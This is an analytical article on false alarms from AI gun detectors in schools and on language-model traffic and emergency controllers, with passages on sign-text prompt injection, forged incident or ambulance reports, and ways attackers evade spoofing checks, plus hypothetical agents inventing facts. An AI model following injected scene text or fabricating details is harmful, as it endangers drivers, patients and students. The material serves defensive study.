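Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with three friends for a ride home after football practice. He told WMAR-2 News that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. Body-camera footage shows officers handcuffing and searching the students, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. None of the students had a gun. About three minutes after stopping the group, the officers noticed a blue Doritos bag in a bin and realized what had happened, according to PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school*.

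The school system's timeline shows that the review of the alert ended 11 minutes before anyone called the police, so a slow review does not seem to have been the problem. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* gives the impression that safety staff cancelled the alert only after the search.

An earlier human check had let the false positive through. Omnilert, the vendor, said its own personnel received an image that closely resembled a gun, which was "verified and forwarded within seconds", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*. The school system's reviewers then caught the error, perhaps partly because they took up to two minutes rather than a few seconds.

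Someone in the police department had helped cancel the alert, and 10 of the 15 people who received it worked for the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. Officers still drove to Kenwood 17 minutes after their colleague had ruled out the threat.

### How the principal missed the cancellation

Under the school system's rules, only its safety department can validate or cancel an alert, and only validated alerts go to the police for a response. Principals receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". So Kenwood's principal had no formal part in the decision, but she had the picture on her phone and could call the school's police officer.

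Maryland's inspector general for education published findings on the incident in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators noted that someone enlarging the picture on a phone might miss the notice that the alert had been cancelled. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and heard from the police that they had cleared the grounds. If she tried the safety staff before she called the school's officer, one answered call could have prevented the whole response.

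Her doubts may also not have been passed on. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, relaying an Ars Technica report, says her message described the object as something that "might not" be a weapon. If this second-hand account is right, a possible false alarm had become a "suspicious person with a weapon" by the time the first officer arrived.

The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. School officials said administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but investigators could not confirm this because there were no attendance logs. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

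Training is probably the weakest of these remedies, because a principal who believes a student has a gun would have to remember a rule about who may call whom. Changing the alert itself would require less of her. If the link in the original message had opened a picture with "cancelled" written across it, she could hardly have missed the word, even after zooming in.

Sending alerts to fewer people would help for a simple reason. Suppose each recipient has a 5% chance of overlooking a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person overlooks it is:

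1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of recipients. With 15 recipients, this is 54%, and with five it is 23%. Most people who overlook a cancellation will do nothing, and the 5% is invented, but each extra recipient is another person who might call the police about a threat that no longer exists.

The inspector general also found no racial bias in the software, reasoning that it analyzes objects and does not use a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects that conclusion. The reasoning does not fully settle the question, because software that never uses race as an input can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Only a comparison of error rates between groups would show whether this software does. Davis also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students. Testing the software cannot answer that, because it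 concerns the principal's decision.

### What the students allege

On 17 November 2026, Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and others. No court has yet ruled on their claims, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

The main dispute is over what the principal knew. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says she overrode the cancellation. The complaint says an automatic cancellation notice went to everyone who had received the alert, and that she sent the school's officer a screenshot more than 10 minutes later. The inspector general agrees that the notice went out but says she did not see it. On the public evidence, she more likely overlooked the notice than deliberately overrode the cancellation. The complaint also quotes laughing texts between the principal and the officer after the search, but these don't show what she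 knew when she reported the alert.

Engel also says the responding officers had the picture of Allen and did not review it before drawing their guns. If so, they missed another chance to stop the false alarm. But the vendor's staff had already looked at an image from the same alert and thought it showed a gun, so a quick look in a police car might not have changed anything.

According to the complaint, the software gave the alert a confidence rating of 90%. As with fire detectors, such a score is not the probability that the alarm is true. According to the inspector general, the school system's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The plaintiffs treat this as proof that more than 99% were false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. This slightly overstates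 the error rate, because an alert about an on-duty officer's gun would be a true positive that needs no police response. The share of alerts that were true could be above 1%, but it was probably far below 90%.

The students want the court to stop the schools from using Omnilert until training and procedures improve. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports that the students say an officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem." Officers who expect a gunman may mistake a sudden movement for a threat, and the cancellation could protect the students only if the officers knew about it.

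Omnilert has apologised to the students. It says its software is meant to send anything that could be a firearm to people for review, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. It also says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The school system told TMZ it uses Omnilert in all its schools, according to *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

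### A clarinet that passed the check

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes' software flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The boy wore camouflage and held a clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to a police report obtained by WKMG News 6 (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, 2025). ZeroEyes says trained employees review every alert before it goes out, so an employee should have reviewed this one.

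Zalaznick's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* describes how a school went into lockdown and police rushed to it. An officer searched classrooms but found no gunman and heard no commotion. Dispatchers then looked more closely at the flagged image and told the officer that the suspected rifle might be a band instrument.

The dispatchers seem to have needed only a longer look at the same picture to recognize the clarinet. Jacobs writes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the human check apparently failed. ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo disagreed, telling The Washington Post, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," in a report carried by the AI Incident Database. He said it was better to send the police than not to.

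There was no gun, so the reading was wrong, but the decision Alaimo is defending could still have been reasonable. Under the cost rule, a 10% chance of a rifle in a school hallway justifies a lockdown if missing a gunman would be more than nine times as bad as a needless lockdown, which it surely would be. But the same reasoning would justify an alert for almost any object that looked a little like a gun, so it doesn't show that the analysts' check works. To show that, the company would have to publish how many false positives its analysts reject and how many they pass on.

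The school put some of the responsibility on the student. According to GDN Online, the principal told parents that he had held the instrument "as if it were a weapon" and asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. The district, which pays $250,000 for the service, calls it an effective deterrent but has given no figures on confirmed threats. David Riedman, who founded a database of school shootings, said such products are unproven and "marketed as providing a lot of certainty and security". ZeroEyes employed Riedman in 2023 and dismissed him the same year, so he has inside knowledge but perhaps also a grievance.

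In Oviedo, the vendor's check let a false positive through, but the correction reached the officer while he was still searching. The school system's check at Kenwood was right, but officers had already searched the students by the time the correction reached them. The Oviedo case ended without a reported confrontation, partly because the dispatchers were already talking to the officer by radio. It may also have been luck that he did not meet the student while he still believed there was a rifle.

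### Do people trust alarms too much or too little?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It could explain why the vendors' staff approved the alerts about the crisp bag and the clarinet, since each reviewer saw an image that software had already labelled as a possible gun. But both images were also ambiguous, and both companies want their staff to send an alert when in doubt. The two cases cannot show which of these factors mattered most.

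In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right and others without it. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97% of those events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable gauges contradicted them. This second error is more like approving a false gun alert. The students were not professionals, though, and their mistakes could not hurt anybody.

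A trial with working emergency dispatchers found almost the reverse. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and flagged 5,242 of them as possible cardiac arrests. The researchers showed a random half of the alerts on dispatchers' screens and withheld the rest.

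| | Alert shown | Alert withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Real cardiac arrests among them | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points was small enough to be chance. Dispatchers failed to recognise 22, or about 7%, of the 318 real cardiac arrests that had an alert on the screen. Accepting every alert would have caught those 22, but dispatchers would also have treated 2,263 other calls as cardiac arrests. Only one alert in eight was correct, so some distrust was sensible.

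People who review gunshot alarms also reject correct ones. In February 2022, SoundThinking's reviewers wrongly dismissed five shootings in Manhattan. Those were about 19% of the real shootings they received for review if a fifth of that month's alerts were real, and just under 5% if all of the alerts were.

The evidence is mixed on whether people believe machines or ignore them. The students relied too much on an aid that was usually right, while the dispatchers received mostly false alerts and sometimes dismissed true ones. In Baltimore County, reviewers cancel around 100 alerts for each one that needs the police. The habit of cancelling helped at Kenwood, but it could lead a tired reviewer to cancel an alert about a real gun. Occasional test alerts with a staged weapon could show whether reviewers are making this mistake, provided the police know about the tests in advance.

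### What a check needs

To catch a false alarm, a reviewer needs better information than the software had. Someone who sees only the frame that misled the detector can easily make the same mistake, especially if the software has already drawn a box around the supposed gun. A few more seconds of video may show a student putting a hand into a crisp bag. A call to the school could also help. In Oviedo, a teacher might have known at once that a boy in camouflage was on his way to band practice.

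Human review takes time. The vendor's check at Kenwood took seconds, and the school system's took up to two minutes. In a real shooting, people can die in those two minutes, so there is a case for sending officers towards the school while the review continues. This makes sense only if the officers know that nobody has confirmed the gun, and if the reviewers can reach them before they confront anybody. For an earthquake alert, even a 10-second review can use up the whole warning time, so ShakeAlert has no human review.

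The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the response as well as close the alert. At Kenwood, the safety department could cancel the alert in Omnilert's system, but the principal's report reached the precinct by phone. The inspector general found that the school system loses control over the alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News. A dispatcher who receives a report about a camera alert could ask the safety department whether the alert is still active, either before sending officers or while they are on their way. A dispatcher who asked at 7:17 would have learned that the alert had been cancelled 11 minutes earlier.

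Finally, the cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert and anyone they have told. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 false alerts and wrongly approve 1% of them, and somebody acts on 1% of the cancelled ones anyway:

wrongly approved: 1,000 × 1% = 10

cancelled but acted on: 990 × 1% ≈ 10

The police respond to about 20 false alarms. Reviewers who made no mistakes would prevent only half of these responses. The other half depend on how cancellations reach the police, which a test of the reviewers' accuracy would not measure.

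A school system could avoid much of this by sending each alert only to the reviewers and telling principals only if the reviewers validate it. Kenwood's principal would then never have received the picture. But in a real emergency, she would learn of the gun up to two minutes later and could not start a lockdown until then. Fewer than one alert in 100 needs the police, so the delay is probably worth accepting as long as a reviewer is always on duty. An unreviewed warning is better than none, so if no reviewer is on duty, the alert should go to the principal automatically after a short time.

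None of this would prevent every false alarm. Police later responded to another Omnilert warning in the same county, at Parkville High School, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Staff moved students so that officers could search the building, and the officers found no threat. If a reviewer had validated that alert, a better way of sending cancellations would not have prevented the search.

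A reviewer can't correct a false negative either, because there is no alert to review. A student injured in the Antioch shooting has sued the gun detection company Omnilert, and his complaint quotes a school spokesman as saying the gunman "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. Someone watching the live cameras might have noticed the gunman, but live monitoring costs much more than checking alerts.

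## What changes when a language model makes the decision?

A language model can respond to situations that no fixed rule covers, such as an ambulance stuck behind a broken-down lorry. But when data from a street is missing, it may write that traffic there is light and give a plausible reason. Researchers have proposed several designs that use this flexibility while limiting the damage from wrong answers. The experiments reported for four designs published between October 2025 and April 2026 did not include tests of how the system copes with missing, faulty or forged traffic data.

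### Changing the lights after a crash

Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, leave second-by-second control to a conventional program and use a language model to adjust its settings after an incident. The model receives the time, place and type of the incident, such as a crash on the western approach. One of the programs they tested is max-pressure control, which gives the green to the phase with the highest score:

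score of a phase = sum of (capacity weight × pressure) for each movement

Pressure is roughly the queue before the light minus the queue after it. The capacity weight represents how many cars a lane can carry, and engineers normally set it in advance.

Suppose 12 cars are waiting on the western approach, 6 on the eastern, and 10 on the northern and southern approaches combined. With clear roads ahead and every weight at 1, the east–west phase scores 18 to the other street's 10 and gets the green. If a crash has blocked the western lanes, most of that green is wasted, so the language model sets their weight to 0. The east–west score falls to 6, and the other street gets the green. If the crash report is false, the model makes the same change, and 12 drivers with a clear road ahead keep waiting.

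Wei and colleagues simulated one intersection during a morning peak, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In heavy traffic, with a crash blocking one approach, the adjusted max-pressure controller cut the average delay by 24%, from 306 to 232 seconds. For roadworks, it cut the delay only from 140 to 135 seconds.

These results depend partly on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Here the documents were six past incidents. Without them, the delay after the crash fell only to 263 seconds. The model could make a bad decision even from a correct report. In one roadworks example, it gave a completely blocked lane a weight of 0.5 instead of 0. With another type of controller and moderate traffic, GPT-4o's adjustments without past cases raised the average delay from 55 to 60 seconds.

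In the simulation, every reported incident had really occurred. The design assumes that accurate descriptions will come from vision-language models watching cameras or from drivers using navigation apps. But vision-language models sometimes report crashes that are not in the video, and researchers have placed false accidents on Waze's map.

A false report could also affect later decisions. After each adjustment, the system uses the language model again to check the reasoning, and it stores the case for future use. In the simulation, this raised the share of slow elderly pedestrians who finished crossing on green from 84% at the model's first attempt to 99% at its second, with DeepSeek-V3 and max-pressure control. The original six cases did not cover these pedestrians. But the check relies on the same incident description as the original decision. It can detect that the model changed the wrong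 lane, but not that a reported crash never happened, so a logical response to a false report would pass and be stored as an example for later decisions.

### A convincing reason for the wrong green

*Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes REG-TSC, a system that gives the language model more direct control. A model at each intersection chooses the next signal phase. When an emergency vehicle is at the intersection or due to pass through it, the system retrieves advice drawn from past emergencies, such as giving an ambulance's lane a green early enough to clear the cars ahead. The model then analyses the traffic, predicts the effect of each phase and explains its choice.

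The study's main result is that emergency vehicles in simulation waited 83% less under REG-TSC than under other methods, on average. Some of those methods left emergency vehicles waiting for more than 1,000 seconds. The best of them overall was GPT-4o mini, which the researchers ran within the same emergency framework. Across the six main scenes, emergency vehicles waited an average of 159 seconds under GPT-4o mini and 81 seconds under REG-TSC, a reduction of about 49%. In two of the scenes, at least one other method did better than REG-TSC. Each run had only six emergency vehicles, so one long delay could change the result considerably.

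The emergency framework seems to help. Emergency vehicles waited longer in all six scenes without the retrieved advice and longer reasoning, by 15% to 284%. The researchers present retrieval as a way to reduce hallucination, but they measured waiting times, not how often the model invented something. They also removed retrieval and longer reasoning together, so the test cannot show how much each contributed.

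The simulator supplied each emergency vehicle's exact position, speed and route. In a sample answer, an ambulance on road 2 is 276.8 metres from the stop line and travelling at 17.4 metres a second. The model correctly calculates that the ambulance will arrive in 15.9 seconds, identifies five cars queuing in its lane and chooses phase 4 to clear them.

Now suppose the position message wrongly places the ambulance on road 1. The model could do the same arithmetic, choose phase 2 for that road and give an equally clear explanation, while the real ambulance approaches a red light. An engineer who reads the explanation would find no mistake in the reasoning, because the mistake is in the input. A forged message about a nonexistent ambulance could get a green light in the same way, since the instructions give emergency vehicles the highest priority.

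### What a safety filter lets through

A system can also check the language model's output before it reaches the traffic lights. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) proposes a design in which a forecasting program predicts the next minute's queues and suggests an action, which the language model accepts or changes. If the model's answer is not in the required format, the software discards it and uses the forecasting program's suggestion.

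A safety filter then checks the action against the signal's rules, which include a green light of 10 to 45 seconds, the required yellow light and protection for pedestrians. If the model chooses a green light that is too long, the filter can shorten it.

Shi gives an example in which 16 cars are waiting to the north, 18 to the south, 8 to the east and 7 to the west. The north–south green has lasted 25 seconds, and the model recommends another 10. The total of 35 seconds is below the 45-second maximum, so the filter should accept it. If stuck detectors had falsely reported the 16 and 18 cars, the filter should still accept the recommendation, because the format and the length of the green would be valid and the filter doesn't check whether the readings match the road. It does limit the harm, because the empty road cannot stay green beyond the maximum.

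There is no evidence yet that the design improves traffic. Shi calls the figures in the results section "illustrative" and says that actual simulation outputs should replace them.

The design consults the language model at useful moments, when queues or waiting times rise sharply or when two phases seem almost equally urgent. A sharp rise can also be a sign of a broken detector or a spoofed queue. At present, the model judges only the suggested action. The designers could also ask it whether the readings make sense, though somebody would have to test how well it answers.

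### Three agents and one false fire

*SORA-ATMAS*, by Antuley, Siddiqui and colleagues, describes a design for managing disasters in cities, with separate agents for weather, traffic and safety. Ordinary software first analyses each agent's data. For example, the safety agent uses an object detector to find fire and smoke in camera footage. Three language models, from the GPT, Grok and DeepSeek families, then each rate the situation's risk and the agent's trustworthiness from 0 to 1.

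The agents can influence one another, but a central program does most of the checking. It calculates its own risk and trust scores from the same sensor readings and compares each language model's scores with them:

error = (difference in risk + difference in trust) / 2

Suppose the detector mistakes steam for fire with a confidence of 0.55. Under the paper's formulas, any detection of at least 0.5 counts as a confirmed hazard, which sets the environmental risk to 1. From here on, the doubt expressed by the 0.55 no longer affects the risk score. An earlier preprint of the same work, *SORA-ATMAS* (2025), suggests a weight of 0.8 for environmental risk in safety services. The other 0.2 goes to the service risk, which reflects the agent's past reliability. If the service risk is 0.25, the total is:

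risk = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85

If the central program's trust score is 0.68 and a language model returns a risk of 0.84 and a trust of 0.66, the error is only 0.015. The answer passes even though there is no fire, because the model applied the formula correctly to a false reading.

The paper's main result is a 35% average reduction in error, which measures this kind of agreement. Antuley and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly measure false alarms or emergency response times.

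The rules for a city-wide response can make matters worse. The system takes the highest risk reported by any agent but averages the agents' trust scores. Suppose the weather and traffic agents report nothing unusual and have trust scores of 0.66 and 0.62. The city's risk is still 0.85, and its average trust is about 0.65. The policy calls for city-wide escalation when risk is above 0.70 and trust is at least 0.60, and it requires human confirmation only if trust is lower. The two agents' normal reports therefore do nothing to lower the city's risk, while their trust scores help keep the average high enough to skip human confirmation. Another rule restricts actions when risk is high, which might limit the response, but the paper does not make clear how the two rules combine.

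Using the highest risk is reasonable because a weather agent may detect nothing unusual during a real building fire. But doing so makes it more important to check the original fire report.

The preprint claimed that comparing the scores ensures that prompt injection (slipping unauthorised instructions into a model's input) cannot get manipulated answers past the policy. The journal version is more cautious, assuming reliable inputs and saying that the system has no dedicated way to detect spoofing or prompt injection. This caution seems right. Because the central program calculates its own scores, the comparison can expose a language model whose scores have been manipulated, but not a false reading that both the program and the model use.

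### Words in front of the camera

An attacker may be able to instruct a model without access to the computer. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University found that text on signs could redirect vision-language models controlling simulated vehicles and a real robotic vehicle. An ordinary car detector might misread a sign, but it cannot follow a written command. A vision-language model processes the operator's instructions and the words in the picture together, and may not distinguish between them.

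The finding concerns models that control vehicles, so it does not show that a sign could take over a traffic signal. Many roadside systems only count cars. The danger would be greater for an agent that interprets camera images and can also change signals or close roads.

Some text in a scene, such as a road crew's "road closed" sign, should affect the decision, so ignoring all text would be a poor solution. A safer approach is to treat the words as evidence about the road rather than as an order, and to compare them with the road authority's list of closures before acting.

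### From steam to a diverted ambulance

When agents pass text to one another, they can start treating a doubtful observation as fact within a few messages. In a hypothetical example, steam rises from a drain beside a main road on a cold morning.

| Agent | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Camera agent | An image of a grey cloud | "Possibly smoke near the eastbound lanes, view partly blocked" |
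| Summary agent | The description | "Smoke on the eastbound lanes" |
| Safety agent | The summary | "Vehicle fire, eastbound lanes blocked" |
| Traffic agent | The fire report | "Eastbound road closed" |
| Dispatch agent | The closure | A detour for an ambulance |

The first description was reasonable. The summary agent dropped the word "possibly", and the safety agent invented a burning vehicle to explain the smoke. The last two agents made sensible decisions based on what they had received.

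The lost doubt changes the ambulance's best route. Suppose the direct route takes 4 minutes and the detour takes 9. If the direct route turned out to be blocked, turning round would cost another 10 minutes. With a probability p that it is blocked, the expected times are:

direct route: 4 + 10p minutes

detour: 9 minutes

The detour is better only if p is above 50%. If the original description meant a 10% chance of a blocked road, the direct route would take 5 minutes on average and would be the better choice. But the dispatch agent received a message that the road is closed, so it sets p to 100%, estimates 14 minutes for the direct route and chooses the detour. The road is clear, and the patient waits five minutes longer than necessary.

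The closure can then seem to confirm the fire. Once the traffic agent has diverted the cars, a camera shows empty eastbound lanes, as it would if a burning vehicle had blocked them. An operator who asks for confirmation might find that three agents agree, although all three rely on the same picture of steam. This resembles the common-cause failure behind the false earthquake alert in Nevada.

People also leave out doubts when they pass on messages, as apparently happened at Kenwood High School. Automated agents could make the same mistake within seconds, before anybody can question it. The safety filter in Shi's design would not stop this chain, because it checks signal rules, not whether there is a reason to close a road.

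One remedy is to attach the original image and description to every later message and to count all reports based on that image as one source. The dispatch agent's input would then include the word "possibly". The word might still not affect the agent's final decision, so a test would have to check that decision as well as the message.

### Mistakes in emergency calls and alerts

Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial could reject the software's cardiac-arrest alerts, and the owner of the Wyze camera in Houston could see from the video that the reported house fire was only brake lights. If an agent had called the fire brigade directly, the brigade could have sent an engine because of the camera's mistake.

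The Copenhagen software only marked calls as possible cardiac arrests. A language model that summarises a call could make other mistakes, such as adding an address that the caller never gave or leaving out the word "not" before "breathing". The trial did not measure how often that would happen. An invented address is harder for a dispatcher to notice than a missing one because it looks like any other address, so the mistake may not be found until the ambulance arrives.

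### Can a language model notice a bad reading?

The best argument for using language models here is that they can compare kinds of information that no engineer thought to connect. During the 2017 Skirball Fire in Los Angeles, navigation apps apparently treated empty roads near the flames as good routes. A language model with access to the evacuation order could infer that the roads might be empty because they were dangerous. In the steam example, it might take into account that nobody had called about a fire and that traffic had been moving normally.

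A fixed rule can also compare a fire report with emergency calls, and will do so faster and more predictably than a language model. The model's advantage is that it can catch contradictions nobody anticipated. Those are hard to include in a test, so a city may have trouble judging how far it can rely on the model to catch them.

Wei and colleagues provide some evidence for this flexibility. Their six past cases included no ambulances, and the model's first attempt to give one priority was suboptimal. After feedback, it found suitable settings, and in heavy traffic with max-pressure control the ambulances' average delay fell from 97.6 seconds to zero. This shows that a language model can learn to handle an unfamiliar situation when the report is true, but not that it can recognise a false report.

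The evidence so far is discouraging, since the three models tested on road scenes from Bangladesh flagged almost none of the misleading images. But those models received only the images, and a larger model that also received detector counts and emergency calls would have more chances to find a contradiction.

A better test would give a language-model controller a mixture of accurate, missing and false readings. Li and colleagues, who are not the group that developed REG-TSC, have done something similar for a different kind of system. To test MDRC, their method for repairing sensor data, they took 3,600 seconds of real roadside measurements, disabled half of the detector channels and checked whether the software could recover the missing data before a controller used it. Other researchers could test a language model on such recordings by adding forged vehicles and false incident reports.

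Anyone testing such a model would need to count both the false reports it accepts and the true ones it rejects. A model that rejected every report of an approaching ambulance would catch all the forged ones, but it would also leave real ambulances waiting at red lights.

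## Which safeguards work, and against which errors?

No single safeguard works against all five sources of error: broken sensors, missing data, ambiguous scenes, misreadings by a model, and spoofing. Digital signatures block messages from unauthorised senders, but not false messages from authorised senders who are dishonest or deceived. Limits on green times reduce the harm from any bad reading without correcting it. The best-documented defence against false vehicle data compares each car's report with images from a roadside camera. In simulation, it detected at least 95% of attacks on I-SIG, the connected-vehicle signal controller, with a false-positive rate of 7%.

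### What a signature can stop

Authentication, which confirms who sent a message, is the right remedy for the Dutch priority radio and the Polish radio-stop. Roads & Bridges' *Vulnerability analysis and defense framework* describes tampering with data from detectors or vehicles as usually more realistic than breaking into a signal cabinet, so the links that carry this data are worth protecting. Authentication also makes it harder for one car to pose as many cars, because each false identity needs its own certificate. The main cost is replacing old equipment.

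A signed message can still be false because the sender is lying, as in the attack on I-SIG, or because someone has deceived the sender. Jiménez and Arquero-Gallego (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, sent false satellite-positioning signals to real connected-vehicle equipment. The equipment calculated false positions and its service got worse, but nothing detected the attack. The driver of a car attacked this way could be honest, and revoking the car's certificate would punish the victim.

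A false message can also spread its effects through the true messages that follow it. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated 76 kinds of attack among 1,870 vehicles, 374 of them attackers. In one recorded sequence, a car reacted to a false message and then truthfully reported its new movement, which influenced another car. No check of the second message could have rejected it, because it was accurate, so a check has to catch the false message before the first car reacts.

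### A queue that grows too fast

A plausibility check tests whether a reading is physically possible and agrees with other readings. Saleh and colleagues suggest limiting how fast a reported queue may grow, as a cheap first filter. Suppose a lane passes about one vehicle every two seconds. The most that its queue can grow in 10 seconds is then:

10 seconds / 2 seconds per vehicle = 5 vehicles

If the reported queue jumps from 4 to 24 cars in less than 40 seconds, the software rejects the report, because a real queue would need at least that long to grow by 20 cars.

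An attacker who knows the limit can add false vehicles slowly. If two real cars join the queue every 10 seconds, the attacker can add three false ones, and the reported growth of five passes the check every time. After 40 seconds the queue contains 12 false cars, more than the 10 per lane that nearly tripled the average wait in Cologne. After 70 seconds it contains 21, so the check has delayed the attack by about a minute.

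A second rule could require a reported queue to shrink during a green light, since false cars never drive away. But an attacker who knows this rule can remove the false cars from the report whenever the light is green. The rule would also reject a true report if a blockage ahead kept real cars from leaving.

Tests must therefore use an attacker who knows the check. The growth limit would detect every attack that uses sudden jumps of 20 cars but none that use the slow version, so a test with only sudden jumps would give the city a perfect score for a defence that is easy to avoid. Designers can sometimes work out in advance which attacks a check would miss. *Detecting Switching Attacks On Traffic Flow Regulation For Changing Driving Patterns* (2025) cites earlier work that derived the mathematical conditions under which an attack on traffic control stays hidden.

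Even without an attacker, the growth limit can reject a true reading. Suppose a radio link fails for a minute while 20 cars arrive. When the link returns, the reported queue jumps from 0 to 20. Software that assumes 10 seconds between readings would discard the correct number, and the 20 drivers would keep waiting. The software should base the limit on the time since the last good reading, which would allow growth of up to 30 cars.

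### Checking a car's report against a camera

*Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System* (Xiang, Niu and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early detector for attacks on I-SIG. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* (Shen, Wan and colleagues) then presented one that uses roadside cameras, the kind of check Chen and colleagues had recommended. Three members of Shen and Wan's team had also worked on the original attack.

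The main difficulty is range. The simulated cameras covered 91 metres, while radio messages can arrive from more than 300 metres away. The software compares nearby cars with the camera's view and estimates where the more distant ones should be, using a standard model of how drivers follow each other:

normal gap = speed × reaction time + stopping distance

At a speed of 15 metres a second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a stopping distance of 7 metres, the gap is 29.5 metres. A car with a much larger gap in front of it has an open road and should be driving at about the speed limit. If it reports that it is crawling, as the late-arrival attack on I-SIG requires, it gets a high suspicion score.

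Honest drivers also behave unusually, for example when they change lanes, so the software does not rely on the score alone. It recalculates the signal plan without each of the five most suspicious cars in turn, and flags a car if leaving it out would reduce total delay by more than a set percentage.

Shen and colleagues tested this on the Michigan intersection from the 2018 study, with the same traffic. The table shows the share of attacked traffic snapshots that the software detected at three false-positive rates.

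| Vehicles connected | Attack | 7% false positives | 3% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Late arrival | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | False queue | 100% | 96.0% | 70.1% |
| 50% | False queue | 99.5% | 98.1% | 78.5% |
| 25% | False queue | 95.4% | 82.0% | 69.6% |

Many of the false positives were cars that had stopped in an empty lane while waiting to merge into the queue beside it. I-SIG estimated that unconnected cars were standing in front of them and planned a long green for that lane. The stopped cars' data was accurate, but ignoring it would still have improved the signal plan.

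At a false-detection rate of 7%, ordinary traffic with no attacker would trigger roughly four to nine false detections an hour, since each simulated run of 4,000 seconds produced about 70 to 140 snapshots. Ignoring one car for one signal plan does almost no harm. But revoking its certificate, which Shen and colleagues mention as a possible response, would penalize honest drivers several times an hour unless revocation required much stronger evidence.

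The figures in the table also depend on the software having access to camera images recorded after the snapshot. When the researchers limited these to 6 seconds, as a live system might, the false-positive rate rose by up to 5 percentage points at a detection rate of 98.1%.

Tripling the camera's normal errors in position and speed made little difference. However, the simulated cameras detected every car within their range, so the tests don't show what happens when fog hides some cars. The tests also used the original 2018 attacks, which were designed before this detector existed. *Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Shen, 2022) lists simultaneous attacks on physical measurements as future work.

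### What other detectors report

Many detectors of false vehicle messages use the same test data, which makes them easier to compare. *VeReMi* (2018) was the first public dataset of this kind and covered five ways to falsify a position. According to Gaber and colleagues, its successor, VeReMi NextGen, covers 15 attacks. Both datasets contain recorded messages, so they cannot show how a wrong decision changes later traffic.

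The share of attackers in the data is also unrealistic. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) reports that 30% of the vehicles misbehave in every VeReMi attack simulation. At that rate, if a detector flags 95% of misbehaving vehicles and 7% of honest ones, 85% of the vehicles it flags are misbehaving. If only one vehicle in 1,000 misbehaves, that figure drops to about 1.3%.

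*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) describes a detector trained to work with incomplete messages. When attackers reported random positions and 20% of values were missing at random, the detector classified 92% of cases correctly and had an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks detected, of 0.86. These two figures are consistent with any false-positive rate from 0 to about 11%, so a city could not tell from them how many honest drivers the detector would flag.

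The same study found that an attacker could often evade the detector by filling naturally occurring gaps in the data with carefully chosen false values, even though training had made the detector better at handling missing data.

*CATS* (2025) tested a trust system in simulations of Berlin and Boston, with an average of more than 27,000 connected vehicles on the road at a time. In one test, 2.5% of vehicles had a bad sensor and another 2.5% were attackers, a more useful mixture than attackers alone. CATS let through 257 times fewer bad messages than a rival system tuned to catch bad messages. But it dropped three times as many good messages as a version of the rival tuned to keep good ones. The value of this trade-off depends on what the messages are for, since losing a few position reports matters much less than losing a crash warning.

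### Comparing one intersection with the next

Most cars that leave one intersection should soon arrive at the next, so intersections could share their vehicle counts to find inconsistencies and average them out. Raphael Stern, the Minnesota engineer who tested false counts on traffic signals controlled by machine learning, suggests this approach, according to CCAT, but he has not simulated it.

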